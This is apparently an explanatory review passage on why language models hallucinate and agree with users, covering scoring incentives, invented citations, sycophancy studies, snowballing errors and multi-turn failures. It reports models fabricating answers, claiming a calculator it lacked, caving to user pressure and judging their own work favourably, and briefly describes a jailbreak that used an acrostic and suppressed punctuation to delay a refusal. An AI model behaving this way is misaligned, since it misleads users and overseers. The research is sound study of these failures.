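Post-training can teach a model to abstain, as it did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Kalai and colleagues argue that such training doesn't go far enough because developers judge models mainly by accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Under this measure, any answer with some chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns an average of 0.1 points, while abstaining earns 0.

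In a review of ten tests from well-known leaderboards, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a 10-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" may earn only 3 or 4 points because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply with some hallucinations can earn 5 or 6. Training on human preferences may also penalise "I don't know" and reward confident, well-formed replies, according to *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025).

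Accuracy does not fully measure a model's performance, as the results of two of OpenAI's smaller models on SimpleQA show. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions on details such as the years in which a certain Mexican politician was vice president.

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
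| GPT-5-mini, told that only correct answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it made almost four times as many errors. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would count, it stopped abstaining and overtook o4-mini in accuracy. Its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong ones by 55.9, so fewer than one in ten of the additional answers were right. GPT-5-mini had evidently been abstaining mostly on questions it couldn't answer. This shift, mainly from abstentions to errors, is what we would expect if the reward controls guessing.

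### Setting a price for errors

The obvious remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers, as some school exams do. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error $-L$. A model that is right with probability $q$ should answer only if its expected score is above zero:

$$q - (1-q)L > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{L}{1+L} = t$$

For a penalty of 3, the threshold $t$ is 75%. At 80% confidence, the expected score is $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$, so the model should abstain. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%.

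No single penalty suits every question. An invented meaning for PGGB does little harm, but an invented weight limit for a lift could be dangerous. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, where each question includes the rules for scoring the answer. A reliable model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala, one of the four researchers, calls the goal "behavioral calibration", which requires the model to abstain whenever its chance of being right is below the threshold. This differs from the calibration in Theorem 1, which a pretrained model can have while hallucinating.

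### Two answers to the same question

To see how scoring affects a developer's choices, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple method for reducing hallucinations on every question in SimpleQA. The model answered each question twice, then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, the program returned the first answer; otherwise it returned "I don't know". The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026.

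The published scores with penalties of 0 and 1 are enough to work out how often each model was wrong. The first score is the share of questions the model got right, and the second is that share minus the share it got wrong. GPT-5 scored 0.49 and 0.05, so it got 44% of the questions wrong and abstained on the remaining 7%. The figures in the table may be off by about a percentage point because of rounding.

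| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check | Abstained, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, it improved every model's score; GPT-5's, for example, rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

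These are the most useful figures here on how often recent models guess, but they don't measure how often a chatbot gets everyday questions wrong, because SimpleQA's questions are deliberately obscure. Newer models have also replaced all four. The differences between the models are more informative. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the fewest correct answers, but its error rate was close to Gemini's because it declined to answer a third of the questions.

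The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question. With a penalty of 1, this alone raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22, GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.07 to 0.14 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.43 to 0.46. With one exception, the models abstained more as the penalty increased.

The models still answered too many questions on which they should have abstained, even though each question included the threshold. Without the consistency check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by never answering. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were correct at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

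Kalai and colleagues also report that with open rubrics, the check helped at every penalty, including zero. But abstaining is pointless when there is no penalty, so in that case they replaced the check with a prompt to pick the better of the two answers. The point or two of accuracy a model can gain this way doesn't show that the original check would help without a penalty.

### Whether better scoring is enough

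OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain. The theory is sometimes read as proving the opposite, but its theorems apply to a model whose probabilities match its training text, and later training can change those probabilities. Kalai and colleagues even say that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated in this sense. They do think that some questions will inevitably have no available answer, so no improvement in knowledge or search would bring accuracy to 100%.

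Avoiding hallucinations can mean withholding correct answers. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.5 to make its best guess, its accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 37% to 46%. Users who can easily check an answer might prefer the guesses. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state how sure they want a chatbot to be, so ordinary questions are more realistic than open rubrics, which state the penalty for a wrong answer. A model that behaves well when the penalty is stated might still guess when it isn't.

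A more serious problem is that changing the reward helps only if the model can tell which of its answers are doubtful. The negative scores suggest that current models often can't, or at least don't act on what they can tell. The work on name recognition also suggests this, since training barely taught Llama 3 8B to abstain when its errors came from a real association. The consistency check has a similar weakness, because a model that makes the same mistake twice passes it. Even with the check, 9% to 20% of answers were wrong. Some of these may be guesses that happened to agree, but others are probably stable errors, which a shortcut or a false statement in the training text could produce.

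The causal claim about leaderboards also lacks a direct test. Kalai and colleagues show that popular tests favour guessing and that models respond to a stated penalty. They didn't train two copies of a model, one on each kind of scoring, and compare how often each hallucinates. GPT-5-mini abstained on most of SimpleQA even though abstaining earned no credit on the leading tests, so developers can resist the incentive. Kalai and colleagues also note that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models. Three of the four authors work or worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in how people explain these errors, although the theorems don't depend on that.

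Accuracy-only tests probably make the problem worse. Changing them would probably make existing methods for reducing errors more attractive, but models would still need a better way to detect their own mistakes.

### Invented references in published papers

References are a good place to look for hallucinations outside the laboratory, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. Older models often invented references. In a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were fabricated.

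*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten commercial models and checked 69,557 references. Of the references that three or more models gave, 95.6% were real, compared with a baseline of 16.5%. This suggests that different models seldom invent the same paper, as one would expect if they are guessing. None of 3,030 replies contained a formal reference unless the prompt asked for one. The paper concludes that requests induce this kind of hallucination. This is true in the narrow sense that a model can't invent a reference without giving one, but the model could also respond to the request by saying that it knows of no suitable paper.

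Some invented references end up in print. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in two large databases and matched 95.1%. They then used a language model to remove non-academic sources and clean up the remaining titles, and searched again, leaving 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they looked for these in Google Scholar.

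Typing errors and gaps in the databases had always made some references untraceable. The researchers therefore used the rate from before chatbots spread as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinated. Their estimates for August 2025 were as follows.

| Collection | Main content | Share of references | Number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
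| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Peer-reviewed biomedical papers | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, the total for 2025 is 146,932. A few fraudulent papers can't account for most of these. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were untraceable rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were untraceable rose by only 0.1 points. The typical case therefore seems to be an otherwise normal paper with one or two references that nobody checked. Peer review caught few of these references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints to publication and found that 85.3% of the untraceable references remained in the published versions.

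A second audit, by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*, found a similar trend but far smaller numbers. According to Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature*, it covered 97.1 million references in PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and identified 4,046 as fake. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the rate by year:

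- 2023: one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference.
- 2025: one in 458.
- First seven weeks of 2026: one in 277.

Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone is twice the total that Topaz's group found over three years. Their different methods explain at least part of the gap. Topaz's group tried to confirm that each suspicious reference was fabricated, which probably misses some. Zhao and colleagues didn't classify individual references, so their estimate would also include any other increase in hard-to-trace sources since 2022. They call their estimate conservative, but the gap is a reason to treat 146,932 as uncertain. Both groups found that the number is growing and that the sharpest rise began in mid-2024.

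Chatbots are very likely the main cause of the untraceable references. The timing fits, and Zhao and colleagues found more of these references in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance. Across fields on arXiv, the correlation between estimated AI use and the rate of hallucinated references was 0.441. These figures don't measure a model's error rate, because authors remove some false references and write many references themselves.

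When the invented references named real people, those people had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable real references. If models picked names in proportion to how often others cite them, this difference should not appear. It could come from a preference for the most probable name, or from the familiarity shortcut that led Claude to credit Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write.

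### Whether readers notice

Experiments published in 2026 suggest that people often fail to recognise confident wrong answers. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* reported in July that people who received AI advice were correct only a third as often and more than twice as confident. The result shows that a confident answer can override people's own judgement. It doesn't mean that AI advice usually makes people less accurate, because the questions were hard and the advice was often wrong.

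Liao and Sundar found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was what they called "ridiculously wrong". They also found that verification tools can make users more sceptical (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, Penn State University).

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave people access to fact-checking while they searched for information with a chatbot. Whether they checked its answers depended mainly on the person, and ranged from always to never. A warmer chatbot made people more likely to agree with its incorrect answers. Those who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate, possibly because a second model is unlikely to make the same wrong guess.

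## Agreeing with the user and building on earlier errors

The user's messages and the model's own earlier guesses both influence what the model writes next. This earlier text is usually a good guide to what should follow, but it can contain mistakes by the user or the model.

When a model agrees with a mistake, it may be using a shortcut by repeating an answer just because it is in the text. It may have learned from human feedback to agree. Or it may be treating the claim as evidence, which is reasonable if the person making it is likely to be right.

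### How a model copies from the conversation

The simplest mechanism for copying is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. Suppose a conversation has mentioned "Orla Venn", an invented name, and now reaches "Orla" again. An attention head in an earlier layer has added information about the preceding token to each token's vector, so the vector for "Venn" records that it followed "Orla". At the second "Orla", the induction head gives "Venn" a high attention weight and raises its logit. Anthropic researchers described this mechanism in 2021. The mechanism works even for names absent from the training data, and it copies misspelt names as readily as correct ones.

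A model can also become more likely to give an answer just because someone has mentioned it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured this in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They inserted sentences such as "One of the listed options is B" before multiple-choice questions. This made B more likely relative to the model's own answer, by at least half as much as when a professor of the subject endorsed B. The sentence gives no real reason to choose B, although a reader might suspect a hint, so the part of the effect that comes from mention alone looks like a shortcut.

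### Answers that change when the user objects

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five now-obsolete assistants in the best-known early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They asked factual and mathematical questions and objected to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 changed 32% of its answers and Claude 1.3 changed 86%.

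Those figures include wrong answers, which a model should change. But the models switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and Claude 1.3's average accuracy fell by 27%. An objection is some evidence of an error, so changing the answer is sometimes reasonable. Here, though, the researchers objected whether or not the answer was correct, so their objections were no evidence of an error.

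In another of their tests, the assistants could say who wrote each of 15 famous poems when asked directly. But when a user attributed a poem to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis, the assistants often repeated the false attribution without correcting it, which makes missing knowledge an unlikely explanation.

### What human feedback rewards

To see whether human feedback encourages agreement, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 judge each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was better written and which agreed more with the user. They then fitted a model of the raters' choices:

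$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature matters, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. The raters also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. The incentive to agree is therefore small in any one comparison, but training applies it many times.

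Developers use such comparisons to train a preference model, which scores replies during later training. The preference model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that endorsed a misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the false reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the false reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

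Human raters also sometimes chose the false replies. They were not the users who held the misconception, so the replies did not confirm any belief of their own, and the persuasive writing probably misled them. Some sycophancy may therefore come from rewarding convincing text rather than agreement itself.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing the update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and that this, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This explanation is OpenAI's own, but it fits what the earlier study found in raters' choices.

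### Two habits with different origins

Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its training against the preference model began, so that training can't be the only cause. Yao and colleagues looked for the origin by testing 13 published versions of open models from different stages of training. They measured how firmly a model holds an answer by its lead over the suggested one:

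$$\text{gap} = \ln p(\text{own answer}) - \ln p(\text{suggested answer})$$

The push is the amount by which a suggestion reduces this gap. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. If a model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 10%, the gap is 1.8, and a push of 2 makes it switch. If the probabilities are 97% and 1%, the gap is 4.6, and a push of 2 is too small to change the answer.

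Base models, which have had only pretraining, already moved towards claims in the prompt. A professor's claim moved them more than a claim from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Later training made the models favour their original answers much more strongly, so they changed them less often, even though the claims still influenced them at least as much. A model may therefore rarely change its answers because it strongly favours the original ones, including those that are wrong.

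The tendency to give way after an objection had a different origin. When the user asked "Are you sure?" and disagreed without giving a reason, the base models mostly kept their correct answers, and every later version gave up more of them. The fully trained models dropped more than half of the answers they had low confidence in and between 6% and 52% of those they were most confident in.

The habit of agreeing with the user was already present after supervised training on example conversations, before any training on preferences. Preference training weakened it in the Tülu 3 family, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. A reward for agreement can strengthen the habit but isn't necessary to create it. Example conversations in which users are right to object might be enough.

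The models changed their answers even more often when the user named another answer. After "I think the answer is B", the chat-trained versions switched to B on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. OLMo 2 switched on all of its firmest answers. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that weighed the claim as evidence would give up firm answers less often than others. Their models had to answer with a single letter, so the results may not apply to models that reason before answering.

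### When the user's claim is good evidence

The weight a model should give a user's claim depends on how often the user is right. Suppose a user picks the right option out of four 70% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the other three. The user is then seven times as likely to say B when B is right (70%) as when A is right (10%), so an answer of B should divide the model's odds for A over B by seven. If the model was 90% sure of A and thought the other options equally likely, its odds should fall from 27 to 1 to about 4 to 1, and it should keep A. If it was only 60% sure, they should fall from 4.5 to 1 to about 0.6 to 1, and it should switch to B.

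*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 on questions they could answer correctly, with support for a wrong answer added to each question. The models gave the wrong answer more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a textbook, than when it was the user's own belief. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's more often than the user's.

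The researchers also told the models that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer. This made little difference, which counts against the idea that the models reach the right answer but say what the user wants to hear. It doesn't rule out a habit of agreeing learned from feedback, because such a habit can persist even when the user won't see the answer. The models also followed the user's unsupported claims more often than those of a neutral third party, so they do seem to give the user's claims some extra weight.

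Making a model defer less to users can also make it reject correct suggestions. On a mixture of right and wrong suggestions, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%, so Opus 5 also missed many useful corrections. Instructions against sycophancy lowered the rates for both users and credible sources. In open models, removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less responsive to reliable sources.

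Models may agree with users through more than one process. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) compared three proposed kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations. The replies were so similar that a classifier reading only the text identified the kind 57.8% of the time, but a probe of the models' internal activity separated all three perfectly from layer 14 onwards. A probe result alone doesn't show that the internal differences affect the replies, though the researchers also found that the three kinds relied on different attention circuits.

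### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues traced what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when a user suggests an answer that the model can't check. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and Claude can't calculate that cosine directly. When the user suggested no answer, Claude gave a number and claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation, although their method could have missed one.

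The researchers then told Claude that the user had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. Claude wrote out steps that led to 4, giving the cosine as 0.8 and multiplying it by 5. The trace showed that Claude got 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer by 5. The real cosine is about 0.755 (with the angle in radians), so the product is about 3.8. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5" moved Claude's answer away from 0.8, which confirms that these features helped produce it.

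When the researchers varied the suggestion, Claude's steps always ended at the suggested answer. But on a similar problem with the square root of 0.64, which Claude could calculate, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. It seems to have relied on the user when it had no answer of its own. Relying on the user is reasonable if the user has done the calculation, but presenting the result as an independent check is a hallucination. The trace doesn't show why Claude used the suggestion, so we can't tell from it whether a learned preference for agreement was involved.

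### Newer models under pressure

In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) tested 38 models in scripted conversations that put them under social pressure. In one, the user insists that 5 × 9 = 54 and becomes contemptuous. In another, the user begs for a backdated doctor's note. The oldest third of the models gave way 43% of the time, compared with 23% for those released since mid-2025. A panel of 60 models showed the same trend.

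Parikh switched off extended reasoning where possible and used only one wording for each situation. Newer models differ from older ones in size and training, so the study can't show what made them firmer. Only some of the conversations involve a factual error. In others, people may disagree about what the model should do, and *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found that research hadn't examined how people perceive such replies.

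A second test by Parikh suggests that a cue in the user's wording can also make models resist agreeing. Parikh asked 45 models to confirm one of two defensible options in each of 20 choices, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Compared with a neutral question, ending with "right?" made early GPT models agree 4 percentage points more often, but recent ones 28 points less often. A model that judged only the options would give the same answer either way. Ending with "maybe?" raised agreement in all 45 models, by an average of 19.6 points, though this is partly reasonable because it also weakens the claim.

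### Defending a wrong first answer

A model's own earlier statements can lead to new errors in much the same way. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4. When the researchers asked whether 9677 is a prime number, GPT-4 answered no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered no.

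"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before working anything out. GPT-4 answered only 16.6% of the questions correctly, and ChatGPT 39.9%. When they were wrong, they always gave a justification. In a new conversation, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own false claims as false, and ChatGPT 67%.

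The low accuracy partly results from the choice of questions. All 500 numbers in the prime test were prime, but only about 11% of whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are. Answering "not prime" is therefore a good heuristic in this range, although it fails on every question in this test. The recognition figures may also be somewhat too high, because the correct response to a false claim was always "no", which favours a model that tends to say it.

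The models could reject most of the false justifications, so missing facts can't explain them. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to training that teaches models to continue text consistently. After "No, 9677 is not prime", a factorisation is the natural continuation, and an admission of error is rare. Results from asking the models to think step by step, which delays the answer, support this explanation. Both models then answered all the senator questions correctly and got at most 10% of the prime questions wrong. But when GPT-4 did make an error, it still built on it in 95% of cases.

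Lindsey and colleagues saw a similar effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They spelled "bomb" with the first letters of the words in a phrase, then asked the model to put the letters together and explain how to make a bomb. Claude wrote the word and began to give instructions, then refused at the start of the next sentence. The trace suggested that the first words of the instructions came mainly from copying, induction and grammar. Telling Claude not to use punctuation made the trick somewhat more effective, apparently because the model had fewer places to break off. Following the earlier text looks like a shortcut here, since a sentence's grammar has no bearing on whether Claude should finish it.

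### Answering before the user has finished

People often explain what they want over several messages, and a model that answers too early has to fill in the missing details. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split up 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming and school maths. A simulated user revealed at most one piece of an instruction per message.

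In one example, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that starts with only the first two numbers might answer 3 hours. Jay loses 8 snowballs an hour to melting, so the correct answer is $60 / (20 - 8) = 5$ hours, and the model has to drop its first answer to reach it.

Across 15 models, performance was an average of 39% lower when the instructions were split over several messages than when they were given in full. The models kept 95.1% of their performance when they received all the pieces in one message, so rewording the instructions explains little of the loss. Splitting them over just two messages lowered performance in the two models tested this way, and the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the others.

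Laban and colleagues ran every test ten times and divided the loss into two parts. If $S$ is the set of scores on one instruction, they define aptitude $A$ and unreliability $U$ as

$$A = \text{90th percentile of } S, \qquad U = A - \text{10th percentile of } S$$

Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. The conference version, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), gives 15% for aptitude. The models could usually still do the task in their best runs but failed much more often in others. The measures exaggerate this contrast on tasks where answers are only right or wrong. A model that drops from ten correct runs out of ten to six keeps an aptitude of 100, while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100.

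The models often proposed complete solutions too early and then relied on them. The best evidence that the earlier conversation harms performance is a test in which the user repeated all the pieces of information in a final message. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when it received the same list at the start. It had all the information in both cases, so the earlier messages must account for the remaining difference.

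Newer models still have this problem. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported in February 2026 that Laban's team had repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards. The drop in accuracy had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks.

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the loss comes from the model's own replies, using five models that included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. In 2,973 finished conversations, they replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. Scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, perhaps partly because some of the deleted replies contained useful work.

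Single replies sometimes mattered more. In 237 conversations where the model had done clearly worse than with the complete instruction, the researchers replaced one reply at a time. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of the conversations. However, they tried about six replacements per conversation, and each gave the model another chance to do better by luck. If that chance were 15% each time, about 62% of conversations would show an improvement ($1 - 0.85^6$). In a control with Qwen3-14B, replacing replies helped more than running the conversation again, so luck is not the whole explanation.

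Answering early can be reasonable, since the user may want a quick draft and have nothing to add. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, therefore attribute models' getting lost in these conversations to a mismatch between what users intend and how models interpret them, rather than to a lack of ability. It is harder to defend a model's keeping an assumption after the user has contradicted it.

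Training results support the view that models have the ability to follow instructions split across messages. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small open models to answer split instructions as they would answer complete ones, and the models reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents, and at least one kept nearly all of its performance without this training. It is less clear whether human feedback teaches models to answer too early. Testing the same model before and after preference training, as Yao and colleagues did for objections, would help settle this.

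Laban and colleagues recommend that users ask the model to summarise all their requests so far, then paste the summary into a new conversation. This keeps the requirements and leaves out the model's earlier attempts, as long as the summary doesn't present the model's assumptions as the user's.

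## Whether these shortcuts fade as models improve

Developers have since replaced many of the models in the studies above, so some of the errors those studies found may be gone. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) measured how quickly such results go out of date. They took 50 widely cited findings about language models and repeated the experiments on 20 models released by eight developers between July 2024 and September 2026.

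For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the results by release date. They then compared the line's value at the end of September 2026 with the effect in the original paper:

$$e = \frac{\text{effect on the trend line, September 2026}}{\text{effect in the original paper}}$$

An $e$ of 1 means the effect is as strong as it was, and 0 means it is gone. Queen and Zou called a finding expired if $e$ was 0.2 or less.

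| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, inventing references, giving up right answers when a user objects |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Failing to combine two facts, losing track of instructions given over several messages, hallucinating on specialised topics |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly matters of preference and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Models favouring their own work as judges, praising what the user likes, choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

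The best-known finding that no longer holds is that models can't count the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model receives the word as one or a few tokens, so its input doesn't separate the letters. Gubailovsky (2026) notes in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a report for the Russian magazine TechInsider, that even strong models used to get this wrong, but current ones almost always answer three.

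Models have become more sycophantic in their praise, giving it more readily when the user has said they like something, but they have largely stopped abandoning correct answers when users challenge them. One possible reason is that developers can train models towards the right answer to a factual question, whereas there is no agreed amount of praise that a poem should get.

### How long a finding lasts

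The expired findings lasted about 16 months on average after publication, according to Gubailovsky. The finding that models reason for too long about simple sums stopped being true after a month and a half, the shortest time of any. The finding that models stereotype Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

The 16-month average covers only findings that have expired. Gubailovsky also reports that about 60% of the effects were still noticeable two years after publication, so a typical finding lasts more than two years, though often in a weaker form.

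Whether a finding counts as expired depends on the size of the original effect. ChatGPT invented 55% of its references in the 2023 study that Queen and Zou repeated, so that finding would count as expired at 11%, which would still be a serious problem for anyone writing a paper. The newest models do much better. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a commentary on Queen and Zou's study, puts the rate for the leading models at or close to zero, although Queen and Zou found that some models still invent references.

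The choice of findings probably makes progress look faster than it is. Developers are more likely to fix a famous failure than an obscure one, and the original prompts have been public long enough to enter training data. With only fifty findings, the true share that have expired could also plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 58%, even if the fifty were a random sample.

Other recent results seem to conflict with the verdicts. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) describes research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which every model gave up accurate answers about the climate after users pushed back. A low average rate of giving way could still produce this result. If a model has a 10% chance of giving way to each objection, it will give way to at least one of five objections 41% of the time ($1 - 0.9^5$). Over 20 questions with five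 objections each, it is almost certain to give way at least once.

The rise in invented references that Zhao and colleagues found in published papers could have happened even if newer models invent fewer of them. Papers take time to appear, some authors use older or cheaper models, and more authors now use chatbots.

Research on language models has the same delay. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared such models and found that the median model was 15.6 months old when the results appeared. In 2024, the median age was 226 days for preprints and 504 days for journal articles. Turner cites an April 2026 article that concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on certain exam questions, but all of the AI's answers came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

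### Changing the rule or catching the mistake

An error can disappear because training has changed the rule that produced it, or because the model no longer relies on that rule, or because something else corrects the mistake. Letter counting could have improved in any of these ways. A model may have memorised the answer for "strawberry". It may spell the word out first, so that each letter becomes a separate token, and then keep a running count. Or it may run a short program, in which case its own ability to count letters may be as poor as before.

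| Remedy | What it does | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | Replace one hard prediction with several easier ones | A wrong assumption in an early step |
| Training on checkable answers | Changes the model's parameters, and so possibly the rule | Errors on tasks that no program can check |
| Calculator or program | Does the computation in the model's place | The model enters the wrong sum |
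| Web search | Supplies a missing fact | The model doesn't search, or trusts a bad page |
| Proof checker | Rejects steps that don't follow | The formal statement differs from the intended one |

Only the second remedy changes the model itself. It usually takes the form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training makes successful attempts more likely. In a common version, the model answers each problem several times and a program gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes that attempt more or less likely in proportion to

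$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward for the group.

Suppose the model that checks only whether a year is divisible by 4 is asked eight times whether 2100 is a leap year. If it applies its rule every time, all eight answers are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero, and it learns nothing. If one attempt includes the exception for century years, that attempt gets $+\tfrac78$ and each of the others gets $-\tfrac18$, so training strengthens the better rule. Asking about 2096 would not favor the better rule, because both rules give the right answer.

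Reinforcement learning can replace a heuristic if the training problems expose its errors and the model occasionally uses a better method. But the reward depends only on the final answer, so an attempt that reaches the correct answer by a shortcut still earns full reward.

This fits the pattern in Queen and Zou's results. Most of the expired findings are failures of ability, many of them on tasks with answers that a program can check. The findings that persisted or grew are mostly about preferences and judgement, which often have no answer to check against. The study measured only behaviour, so it can't show that this kind of training caused the difference. Larger models, better data and deliberate fixes could each have contributed.

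Self-preference is a particular problem because developers often use one model to grade another when no program can do the grading. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own work and sometimes more so. If a model with this bias supplies the rewards in training, the training meant as a remedy can pass the bias on.

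### What the proofs of 2026 establish

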